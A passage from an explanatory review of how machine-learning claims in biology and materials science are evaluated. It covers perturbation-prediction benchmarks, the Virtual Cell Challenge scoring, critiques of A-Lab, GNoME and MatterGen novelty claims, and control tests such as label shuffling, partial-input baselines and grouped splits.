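Larger studies have since found that how well these models perform depends on what the metric measures. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. For unseen single genes, the correlation between predicted and measured expression exceeded 0.95 on most datasets and was highest for the weakest perturbations. This is very weak evidence that a model can predict a perturbation's effects, because most genes barely change and a copy of the control cells would also correlate strongly.

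The same models were much worse at identifying the genes that had changed. PerturbNet did best, with an average overlap of 0.56 between its predicted lists and the true ones. Most of the others failed to recover the affected genes reliably in several datasets. PerturbNet predicts a population of varied cells, which helps because the statistical test for a changed gene depends on how much individual cells differ. scGPT's predictions moved closer to the population average the longer it trained. When at least one gene in a pair had appeared in training, the additive and linear baselines often beat the more complex models, as they had in 2025.

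In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in a dataset of immune cells from several donors. When they held out the least typical donors, all six predictors and three baselines had response correlations above 0.9, but only about 35% of the 50 genes each predicted to be most affected matched the real top 50. The dataset contains only one treatment, so a model can get a high correlation by repeating the other donors' average response. In a test on new drugs, two models were right about 81% of the time about whether a gene's activity would rise or fall, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the true size.

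Lists of affected genes also reflect the shared response, because some genes react to almost any perturbation. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen used a simple majority vote to predict whether a gene would change, or in which direction. The vote was right 62–80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

Average scores over a whole test set also hide large differences between perturbations. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* covers nine datasets and finds that simple rules nearly solve about 40% of the predictions, so a complex model can do little better on those. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) examines perturbations whose responses are unlike any in the training data. Every predictor it tested lost most of its accuracy on them, and overall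 the foundation models scored in the same range as simple regression and the mean.

The critics' evidence therefore applies best to predictions of overall expression and of the effects of perturbing two genes whose individual effects are known. Deep models have their strongest case in tasks that require telling perturbations apart or identifying the genes they affect. Biologists usually need this when choosing their next experiment, but the gains so far vary with the model and the dataset.

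### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started an annual contest in 2025 to measure progress on new data. Arc silenced 300 genes in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. *Arc Institute Opens Virtual Cell Challenge With $175K in AI Benchmarking Prizes* (Kasianov, 2025) reports that Arc used 150 of the genes for training, 50 for validation and 100 for the final test, and scaled the scores against the average of the training data. More than 300 teams made final submissions.

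Three metrics determined the 2025 ranking:

- The differential expression score measured how well a team identified the genes that rose or fell.
- The mean absolute error measured the average size of the mistakes across all genes.
- The perturbation discrimination score measured whether each prediction was closer to its own true response than to the responses to other perturbations.

A prediction's discrimination score is 1 − k/(N − 1), where k is how many of the other N − 1 true responses are closer to the prediction than the correct one is. A perfect match scores 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. A model that predicts the same response for every perturbation also averages 0.5, so this strategy doesn't inflate the discrimination score as it does Pearson delta, though the score has a weakness of its own.

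Arc measured closeness by adding up the absolute differences across genes. Suppose that there are only two measured genes. The true response to A is (6, 2) and the true response to B, a weaker perturbation, is (0, 1). A model's prediction for A is (1, 1), and its makers then multiply it by ten:

| Prediction for A | Distance to A | Distance to B | Closest match | Average error per gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
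| (1, 1) | 6 | 1 | B (wrong) | 3 |
| (10, 10) | 12 | 19 | A (right) | 6 |

Scaling up the predictions added no biological information and doubled the error, yet it changed the result from a failure to a perfect match. Weak responses lie close to zero, so any small prediction is near them. Larger predictions lie farther from zero, so matching then depends more on their direction than on their size.

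Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, derived this for ordinary straight-line distance as well. For a prediction p multiplied by c, the true response t and a rival response u,

|cp − t|² − |cp − u|² = |t|² − |u|² − 2c p·(t − u).

Here c is the multiplier, not the control expression. The right answer ranks higher when the left side is negative. As c grows, the last term outweighs the rest, and the result depends on whether p aligns better with t than with u.

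The group used responses from K562 cells to predict those of the contest's stem cells for 115 shared genes. The discrimination score was barely above 0.5 with either distance measure, but close to 0.8 when they compared only directions. When they multiplied the same predictions by increasingly large constants, the distance-based scores rose sharply and then leveled off.

Liu and colleagues deny that this is "hacking", and they are partly right, because scaling can't help a model that predicts the same response for every perturbation. A high score still requires some information about individual perturbations. But the contest's stated aim was to forecast what an experiment would measure, and the inflated predictions no longer do that. The group suggests comparing only directions, or fixing the length of every prediction before scoring it.

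### How the 2025 entrants used the scoring

The error metric could have penalised such inflation, but almost every model did worse on it than the training average, and doing even worse carried no further penalty. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that this effectively removed the metric from the competition and that the best teams concentrated on the other two.

The scoring strongly shaped the leading entries. The third-placed team, which included Liu, scaled its predictions by a factor chosen to suit the discrimination score. The runner-up had worked out that this score carried about twice the weight of the differential expression score, and designed its model around the metrics. The winners, from the company BioMap Research, combined a foundation model with plain statistics because "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines".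 They supplied the shared response directly by giving the model each gene's average expression and how often the gene had changed in the training data.

A much simpler model, a regression method first described in 1970, also did well. The company Turbine entered it under the team name Mean Predictors. It led the public ranking for a while and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

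Arc did not want to change the rules during the contest, so it added a Generalist Prize for the best average rank on seven metrics, including the original three. Altos Labs won it with a network that generates whole populations of cells. Turbine's team came third in that ranking, according to its paper *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026). Judging entries on more metrics made it harder to win by exploiting one of them, but a simple model could still compete. Arc concluded that the models were not yet consistently beating naive baselines across all the metrics.

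### New cell lines in 2026

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, which describes the second contest, acknowledges that a narrow scoring function can lead teams to optimise for the metric instead of the biology. The final ranking now combines six metrics. Arc also released no training set. Teams had to predict the effects of silencing genes in six cell lines, three for the public ranking and three for the final test. For each line, they received only gene expression data from undisturbed cells and a list of the genes to silence.

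No team could therefore take an average from Arc's own perturbations of the test cells. Teams could still use responses from other cell lines, since the rules allowed any training data, including a team's private experiments. That makes the average response to silencing the *same* gene in other cells the most demanding simple baseline. The success of the linear model that used perturbation data from a second cell line suggests that this baseline would be hard to beat.

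The sequencing company Illumina won in November 2026 with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). According to that headline, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. Illumina (2026) describes its win as "powered by" its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of perturbation data. The result is good evidence that such data help in unfamiliar cells. It is less clear how much the prediction algorithm adds. Scoring a plain average of the atlas's responses to the same genes on Arc's hidden data would help to answer that.

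## Claims of new materials and how novelty was checked

A claim to have discovered a material is harder to check than a prediction about a gene, which an experiment can test directly. Someone has to show that the compound exists and that nobody had made it before. Even if the prediction was in some sense right, the claim can fail because the compound was already known, the laboratory made something else and misidentified it, or the compound was in the model's training data.

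Critics challenged claims of new materials published in *Nature* between 2023 and 2025. The claims concerned A-Lab, a robotic laboratory; GNoME, Google DeepMind's list of predicted crystals; and MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. In each case, the main objection was that the predictions put atoms in an ordered arrangement when real atoms would probably mix.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

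In table salt, sodium and chlorine atoms alternate in a regular grid. If potassium replaces some of the sodium, it scatters at random over the sodium positions, which makes a disordered compound. In an ordered compound, the potassium would take particular positions in a repeating pattern. Chemists can vary the proportions of a disordered mixture like this continuously and call the whole series a solid solution, so a mixture with a new proportion is not usually considered a discovery.

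Predictions of new materials mostly rest on calculated energies of ordered crystals at absolute zero, as Jakob and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*. A compound counts as stable if

E(compound) − E(best mixture of competing compounds) ≤ 0,

where the mixture contains the same elements in the same proportions. Chemists say that such a compound lies on the convex hull, the lower edge of a plot of energy against composition.

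The high temperatures in a furnace favour disorder in crystals. When two metals share a set of positions equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is 0.076 electronvolts. An ordered arrangement is stable only if ordering lowers the energy by more than that, and ordering metals of similar size and charge lowers it only a little. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that chemists have made, contain some disorder.

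### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built A-Lab and worked with researchers from DeepMind. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. It ran 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds, where they were marked "theoretical" because they were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). Software proposed recipes based on earlier literature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an algorithm adjusted the recipe if the product was wrong.

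To identify each product, A-Lab used X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ where

λ = 2d sin θ,

because the waves from successive layers then reinforce each other. The detector records a peak at 2θ, and the positions and heights of all the peaks make up a pattern that software can compare with a simulated one. Szymanski and colleagues first corrected the sizes of the predicted crystals, since the energy calculations tend to make chemical bonds too weak. In a step called Rietveld refinement, the software then adjusted the details of a candidate structure until its simulated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible. This also gave an estimate of how much of the sample the compound made up.

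### The reanalysis

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through 43 products, including two that had needed human help. The A-Lab paper classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target was less than half of the sample by weight. Leeman and colleagues, who work at Princeton and University College London, found four kinds of error among the 36:

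| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already in the ICSD | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one error, and only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none. The group concluded that none of the 43 products was new.

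The prediction for Mg₃NiO₄ was partly right. In the predicted structure, nickel sits at the corners of a cube 4.2 ångströms wide and magnesium at the centres of its faces. With the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula above puts a peak at 21.1°. Its height is proportional to (f_Ni − f_Mg)², where f measures how strongly an atom scatters X-rays and is roughly its number of electrons, 28 for nickel and 12 for magnesium. If the metals mix at random, every position scatters equally on average and the peak disappears. A-Lab's pattern had no peak at 21.1°, as expected if the metals were mixed at random.

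The rest of the pattern fitted a well-studied solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The width of its repeating cube falls steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's product measured 4.203, so nickel occupied about (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) = 26% of the metal positions. The robot had combined the metals in roughly the requested proportions, but they lacked the ordered arrangement that would have made the compound new.

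Other cases are less clear. A-Lab reported five oxides of lead and antimony in which a third metal takes some of the antimony's positions. Chemists had described disordered versions of these oxides in the 1980s. In one of the five, the third metal is tin, which has 50 electrons to antimony's 51, so X-rays can hardly distinguish an ordered arrangement from a random one. Leeman and colleagues fitted this pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide, and preferred that explanation because it requires no new material. The data do not rule out order in this sample, but they do not prove that A-Lab made a new compound.

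The group had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, without details of the instrument, and did not present its fits as definitive. This weakens its alternative identifications for the messier samples. It matters less to the criticism that evidence of order was missing, because the A-Lab team was responsible for supplying that evidence.

### Checks that left out the same possibility

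A-Lab had three apparent safeguards: a stability calculation, a novelty check and an X-ray match. All three relied heavily on the Materials Project, which contains no disordered compounds. In simplified form, the X-ray software chose

structure = the h in H with the smallest misfit to the data,

where H is the set of structures it considered. If the true product is not in H, the software has to choose something else. An ordered version of that product is a likely choice, because the two patterns may differ only in a few weak peaks.

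A good match supports the ordered structure only to the extent that the ratio

P(good match | ordered) / P(good match | disordered)

exceeds 1. For the tin compound it is close to 1, so even an excellent match is almost no evidence of order. For Mg₃NiO₄ it could be large, but only if a match has to include the peak at 21.1°. Adding a second program that used the same H would have produced more agreement without more evidence, a problem that also affects AI systems that check their own experiments.

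When an ordered structure fitted badly and the A-Lab team suspected mixing, they tried a disordered version and still counted the target as made. Most of these disordered versions were already in the ICSD, which left no grounds for calling those compounds new.

*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes how a novelty check that leaves out known disordered compounds will label their ordered versions as discoveries. Listing every possible ordered version of every known disordered compound would solve this, but it would take too much computation.

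### The correction in *Nature*

*Nature* published an author correction to the paper in 2026 but did not retract it. In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The title now refers to the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials instead of "novel materials".

The correction also lowered the count. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They then re-examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, compared with 71% originally. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 successes that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

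The two sides define success differently, which helps explain the gap between their numbers. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, while Leeman and colleagues required evidence of the predicted order. Under the looser definition, A-Lab still shows that robots and software can plan and run syntheses and usually obtain something close to the requested compound. However, the claim that it discovered 41 materials has not held up.

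### GNoME's list of crystals

GNoME's critics were judging computational predictions, not A-Lab's experiments. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also draws this distinction. In the 2023 *Nature* paper on GNoME, Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind reported 2.2 million structures more stable than the combinations of compounds then in the databases. They listed almost 400,000 as stable and called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

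Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They examined the first 250 of 2,047 entries in an online selection, then ten drawn at random from the full list of 384,870. All ten had a recognisable counterpart in the ICSD, usually with higher symmetry.

Ten is a very small sample. Even if none of the ten has a new type of structure, up to 26% of the list could, with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26), or about 100,000 entries. The first 250 entries were also not a random sample.

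Cheetham and Seshadri's statistics for the full list are stronger evidence. The list's four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the other side. Together they cover about 34% of entries. Only one type without such a centre is among the 24 most common in the ICSD, and it accounts for about 1% of known structures. One would expect this difference if the calculations had forced similar metals into separate positions, which lowers a crystal's symmetry. The entry for TbSmSeO₂, for instance, has terbium and samarium in separate positions, although they are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. The list also has 41,667 entries (11%) that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium.

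*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) gives some idea of how many entries might be disordered. Its model classified 55,619 of GNoME's four-element compounds as makeable. Of these, 45,195 (81%) contain at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. Most of the 45,195 (39,067) include two metals whose atomic radii differ by less than 15%, which makes mixing possible but does not prove it.

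In *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind told 404 Media, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." The company said that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design, and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. In slides for DeepMind, Aykol (2024) put the number at 736 and described new four-element chlorides that chemists made with help from GNoME's stability figures.

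The 736 matches are good evidence that the calculations can identify real compounds. They do not give a success rate, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A compound that other chemists made independently is also not GNoME's discovery. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves thought the approach was sound and the overall compositions were credible, and they expected some of the entries to be truly new. GNoME's results can therefore still be treated as a very large list of candidates. It is unclear how many of these are materials "known to humanity", since knowing a compound normally means having made it.

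### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft knew about this problem. In their 2025 *Nature* paper on MatterGen, they compared the model's output with known structures using a method designed to match ordered crystals with disordered ones, as *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes. To test the model, they made one of its predictions, TaCr₂O₆, in the laboratory. They reported that the tantalum and chromium had mixed, but presented the compound as new.

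Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified MatterGen's material as a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, which chemists had first reported in 1971. The two structures look different because one is rotated by 90°, but their atoms occupy the same positions to within the measurement error. Microsoft's reference set for checking novelty included the disordered oxide, and MatterGen's training data contained three ordered versions of it.

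The predicted compound has two chromium atoms per tantalum atom, while the known one has equal numbers of each, so MatterGen did not simply reproduce a training example. Juelsholt argues that the difference is unimportant because both compounds belong to one solid solution, which keeps the same structure from pure chromium oxide up to about 65% tantalum.

Juelsholt also refitted Microsoft's X-ray data and disputed the team's account of what it had made. The original fit had set the atoms' thermal vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. In the new fit, tantalum filled 43% of the metal positions, closer to the known compound's 50% than to the predicted 33%. Chromium oxide made up 10% of the sample by weight, compared with 2% in Microsoft's fit.

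The exact composition is still uncertain. Juelsholt did not know the instrument's details and had to assume a correction for it. With much smaller vibrations, the fit gave 41%. A rough mass balance gives about 40% in the main compound, assuming that the starting powders had the intended proportions and that a tenth of the product was chromium oxide. These figures put the product roughly midway between the prediction and the known compound.

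The material did not perform better than the known compound either. Zeni and colleagues measured a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 169 gigapascals, while the known compound's is 181.

Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a reply. The original paper had acknowledged that some predicted iron oxides were probably ordered versions of known disordered ones. Juelsholt found no other previously reported compounds among MatterGen's public predictions. The critique therefore refutes the paper's one laboratory demonstration of a new material, but it provides little evidence about how often the model's other predictions are new. MatterGen did propose a composition that reacts to form roughly the expected structure.

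### What independent synthesis has found

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tested predictions from three large public databases: the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and Alexandria. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one database listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, annealed some of the samples for a week at 1,000 °C, and fitted both ordered and disordered structures to the X-ray patterns.

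| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| Another ordered structure, predicted to be slightly less stable | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate compounds | 11 |
| Unidentified | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered products were already in the literature, although the databases had not marked them as known. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new by the strictest standard. A 1974 paper had reported YCoSi₃ without giving its structure, and YAl₃Cu₂ was a new composition in a structure already known for those elements.

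Even careful fitting could not determine whether three of the ten compounds listed as disordered were actually ordered. In two of them, the uncertainty is about how iron and cobalt are arranged. These metals differ by only one electron, so ordering would add diffraction peaks no higher than 0.04% of the strongest one.

Di Gianluca and colleagues describe earlier tests with very different success rates. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all ordered and previously unreported. They had chosen a well-understood chemical family and mostly picked compounds with a large predicted stability margin. Narayan and colleagues made none of 15 predicted sulphides and selenides. Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 database targets, but six of the seven had apparently been reported before. None of these studies directly tested GNoME or MatterGen. Arc melting can also trap disorder because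 the sample cools quickly.

The Florida group also found criteria for picking better targets, one of which does not assume that the compound is ordered. It uses a model by Jakob and colleagues that estimates from a compound's formula alone how likely its elements are to share positions. None of the 14 targets with a probability above 0.5 formed as an ordered compound. Eleven targets had a probability below 0.2, lay below the OQMD hull and had a structure that calculations showed would not distort spontaneously. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers identified these criteria after seeing the results, so the success rate of 8 in 11 probably overstates how well they would work on new targets.

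## Tests that tell a shortcut from a real signal

Making a predicted compound and identifying the product can take weeks. Many shortcuts show up in much faster tests, some of which need only a few extra lines of code. Most of these tests work like a laboratory control, in which an experimenter leaves out the ingredient that supposedly matters and checks whether the result still appears.

### Controls borrowed from the laboratory

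Chuang and Keiser turned their random-number experiment into a general method in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (2018). They warned that algorithms readily exploit confounders and experimental artifacts, and urged researchers to design demanding experiments to check that a good score comes from a meaningful model. Keiser (2019), in *the logic of exclusions*, a set of workshop slides, lists three such controls with the question behind each:

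- Opening the black box: does the model make scientific sense?
- The method of multiple models: is a confounder driving the prediction?
- Outperforming the straw model: does the model break when you remove what matters?

Keiser took the reasoning from "strong inference", a method John Platt described in 1964. A researcher lists rival hypotheses, runs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and repeats the process with those that remain. For example, an X-ray model may have learned to recognise pneumonia, or it may have learned to recognise the hospital. Both hypotheses predict a high score on a random split, so a high score can't rule out either one.

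### Shuffling the answers

The simplest control destroys every link between the inputs and the answers:

1. Randomly reassign the recorded answers among the examples.
2. Repeat the whole analysis, including data cleaning, choice of inputs, splitting, tuning and training.
3. Record the score, then start again with a new shuffle, perhaps 1,000 times.
4. Calculate p = (k + 1)/(b + 1), where b is the number of shuffles and k is how many of them scored at least as well as the real data.

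Chemists call this shuffling test y-randomisation. *Machine learning methods in chemoinformatics* explains that shuffling leaves no meaningful signal to model, so a good score on shuffled answers counts heavily against the claim.

The result of the test can depend on when the answers are shuffled. In the earlier example, copying premature-birth recordings before the split let a model score 91% on pure noise. Shuffling the answers before the copying would reproduce the 91% and expose the error. Shuffling them afterward would give copies of the same recording different answers, so the score would drop to 50% and the test would miss the error. *Machine learning-driven multifunctional peptide engineering for sustained ocular drug delivery* describes a sound version of the test, in which the researchers put the shuffled answers through the same model selection and testing as the real ones.

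The test cannot show that a real signal is irrelevant. Take the two hospitals again, with 2,000 patients and a model that reads only the mark on North's X-rays. On 400 test patients, it is right about 90% of the time. With shuffled answers, its accuracy would nearly always be between 45% and 55%. None of 1,000 shuffles would come close to 90%, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The model passes because shuffling breaks the answer's link to the mark as well as its link to the lungs.

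Researchers often conclude more from the shuffling test than it shows. *Predicting affinity and potency of new psychoactive substances at cannabinoid 1 receptor* treats a fall to chance as proof of "a true connection between the descriptors and the outcome". There probably is a connection, but it could depend on an artifact. *Mechanism-aware and explainable artificial intelligence for drug release prediction* treats a low R² after shuffling (0.06–0.07) as a sign that nothing leaked between the training and test sets. But if the training set had contained near-copies of a test case, shuffling would have given them answers unrelated to that test case's answer and hidden the leak.

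A weaker version of the test, which shuffles only the test-set labels and does not retrain the model, can't distinguish a shortcut from a real signal. *Development and experimental validation of a machine learning model*, a study of antimalarial drugs, used this version and reported that accuracy fell from 0.917 to 0.508. Any model would show a similar result, because roughly half of its predictions will match random labels when the two classes are about equally common.

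### Shuffling within each hospital

A more informative control breaks every link between the inputs and the answers except the one through the suspected confounder. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, does this by shuffling the answers separately within each level of the confounder, here each hospital, and then retraining the model. North still has 900 patients out of 1,000 labelled ill, but the labels no longer depend on whose lungs are diseased. If the real score is no better than the shuffled scores, it is not evidence that the model learned anything about the disease.

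Suppose again that a sign in the lungs is correct for 85% of patients at both hospitals. The expected AUCs are:

| What the model uses | Real answers | Shuffled across all patients | Shuffled within each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Mark and lungs | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Lungs only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The mark-only model fails, and the model that uses both the mark and the lungs passes. The lung model in the bottom row never used the mark, but it still scores 0.72 after shuffling. Diseased-looking lungs are more common at North (78% of patients, against 22% at South), so they still predict the shuffled answers to some extent. The score therefore doesn't show that the hospital accounts for much of the lung model's performance.

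Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, proved that the method has this bias. In a linear model with standardised variables, the average covariance between an input X and the shuffled answers is

θ_XA θ_AY + θ_XY θ_AY²,

where θ_XA is the confounder's effect on the input, θ_AY is its link to the answer and θ_XY is the answer's effect on the input. Only the left-hand term is the confounder's own contribution. For the lung sign that term is zero, but the other is 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.448, which corresponds to the AUC of 0.72. The shuffle can therefore show that a model learned something besides the confounder, but it does not measure the confounder's share.

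Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose checking instead whether predictions still depend on the confounder among people with the same true answer. The lung model labels 85% of ill patients as ill at both hospitals, while the mark model labels all of them as ill at North and none at South. This check can also mislead if one hospital's patients are sicker, since a sound model would then score them differently. The group applied its tests to phone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, where age was the confounder. They found that matching participants by age stopped the classifier from learning age, but a common correction that subtracts age's estimated effect from each input did not.

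*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes another restricted shuffle, which mixes the values of each input among examples that have the same answer. This preserves each input's own link to the answer but breaks the link between combinations of inputs and the answer. Researchers could adapt this to drug binding by swapping proteins among the binders and, separately, among the non-binders. If the model's score stayed about the same, its performance would not depend on how a particular protein and ligand fit together.

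### Rival models without the claimed information

Researchers can also train a second model without the information the main model supposedly uses. They choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train the new model from scratch, and score it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes this procedure. The remaining part might be a ligand without its protein, the silence between words, or only metadata such as the author, hospital and year. If the second model does about as well as the main model, the main model's score is not evidence for the claimed relationship.

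Blanking part of the input to a trained model tests whether the model depends on that part. However, the score may also fall because the training data contained no blanked inputs, which is why it matters to retrain the model with that part blanked.

Replacing each molecule's features with fixed random numbers, as in Chuang and Keiser's experiment, removes the chemical information but still identifies the molecule. Drawing new random numbers for every reaction removes the identity too, so the R² should be about zero or below. A high score in this second test would point to a fault elsewhere, such as a mistake in the scoring code.

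Simple baselines, such as predicting the average or the value of the most similar training example, may have all the information but can make only limited use of it. They should be tested on the same data split as the main model, with a metric that separates good predictions from poor ones. The test cases should also include some that the baseline is bound to get wrong. Jesús Estrada of the Princeton yield group told Chemistry World that a fair test set needs extreme outcomes, because models trained on random inputs cannot predict those.

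### Two errors of inference

If a model succeeds without the information that the main model is claimed to use, that does not show that the main model took the same shortcut. The best evidence for this comes from language research. In a standard task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In one popular dataset, a model that sees both sentences is right for 91% of examples, and a model that sees only the second is right for 70%, because the people who wrote the sentences had habits of wording that hint at the answer.

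*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested whether the full model was using the first sentence. The researchers took examples that a cruder model had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. A model that relied on the second sentence alone would keep giving the old answer. On 300 edited examples from this dataset, the full model gave the new answer 73% of the time, while a simple word-based model did so 16% of the time. The full model had evidently learned to use both sentences even though a shortcut was available. But it scored only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows", so it still relied on the shortcut to some extent.

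The opposite error is to conclude that the data contain no shortcut because a rival failed. Feng and colleagues built a dataset of sentence pairs with a code word in each sentence. Every code word appeared equally often with all three answers, so neither word alone helped predict the answer, but the two together identified it perfectly. Real data contain weaker versions of this. Adding the last noun of the first sentence to a rival's input raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had been getting wrong. In a drug-binding dataset, the protein and the ligand might each be uninformative alone but together identify the laboratory that ran the test.

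Finding out whether a model relies on a cue requires changing that cue and nothing else. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for the mistake in another AI system's work, moves one cue and leaves the mistake where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. DeGrave and colleagues did the same with X-rays by swapping the left-right markers.

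If editing is impractical, researchers can score the model on the cases that the shortcut gets wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* adds that the losses should be reported too, because

accuracy of model − accuracy of shortcut = gains − losses.

At the two hospitals, the lung-only model is right for 85% of patients and predictions from the mark alone are right for 90%, so the lung model looks worse. But the lung model is also right for 85% of the patients whom the mark gets wrong. Compared with using the mark, it gains 8.5 percentage points of overall accuracy from these patients and loses 13.5 points from the rest. A model that copies the mark would gain nothing from the patients whom the mark gets wrong. There can be few such patients, however, and some may only appear to be errors because their recorded answers are wrong.

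### Grouped and time splits

For a grouped split, researchers choose a grouping that might carry an artifact, such as laboratory, and hold out each group in turn. For a time split, they train on data from before a date and test on later data. A score far below the random-split score means the model depended on something the groups or periods do not share.

A lower score on held-out groups does not necessarily mean the model learned an artifact. New groups often contain unfamiliar molecules or sicker patients, and holding groups out also shrinks the training set. A comparison run that removes the same amount of data at random can show how much of the drop comes from the smaller training set. A high score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut may be present in every group. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains could still score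 well at a new hospital, since every hospital uses them.

Grouped splits can also be too harsh, because the right split depends on how people will use the model. For the Buchwald–Hartwig data, a chemist who has run 70% of a plate and wants to estimate the rest can use the random forest's R² of 0.92 on a random split as a guide. For a new halide, the relevant R² is 0.20, the model's score on unseen halides. Drug chemists often spend months making variations on one molecule, and testing a model only on families it has never seen would lead them to reject one that could help them. A time split within the project would imitate their work better. Researchers who choose a more lenient split, however, cannot use the result to claim that the model works on new chemistry.

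### Changes with a known physical effect

Researchers can test for a shortcut by making some changes to the input that should alter the prediction, according to known science, and others that should not. For example, filling a protein's binding pocket with bulky side chains should push the ligand out, but moving a hospital's token in an X-ray should not affect the diagnosis. If the model responds differently than expected to either kind of change, it may be relying on a shortcut.

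*Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) proposes building datasets in which each example includes the simulation that produced its answer. An engineer could change a bracket's metal, rerun the simulation and compare the result with the model's prediction. Wilke writes that changing a suspected feature in this way "settles it", though this is true only within the simulation. As Wilke acknowledges, software has to infer the simulation's settings from an image or other measurement, so the comparison's reliability depends on how accurate that inference is.

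Edited inputs can also be unlike anything in nature, so a model may fail on them and still be reliable in ordinary use. Passing such a test is limited evidence too, because a model can respond correctly to one edit and not to others.

### Prospective tests

In a strong prospective test, researchers record the model's predictions in advance and include cases where the shortcut and the claimed relationship lead to different predictions. They also test some candidates that the model predicts will fail and some chosen by a simple baseline. If the model's picks succeed no more often than the baseline's, its added complexity isn't justified.

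Testing on new measurements rules out leaked test answers, but not a shortcut that still works. The mark-based model would be right about 90% of the time on next year's patients at North and South. The Mac1 study used a single intact pocket, so it could not show whether the models' predictions would change for a broken one.

### Heat maps and feature attributions

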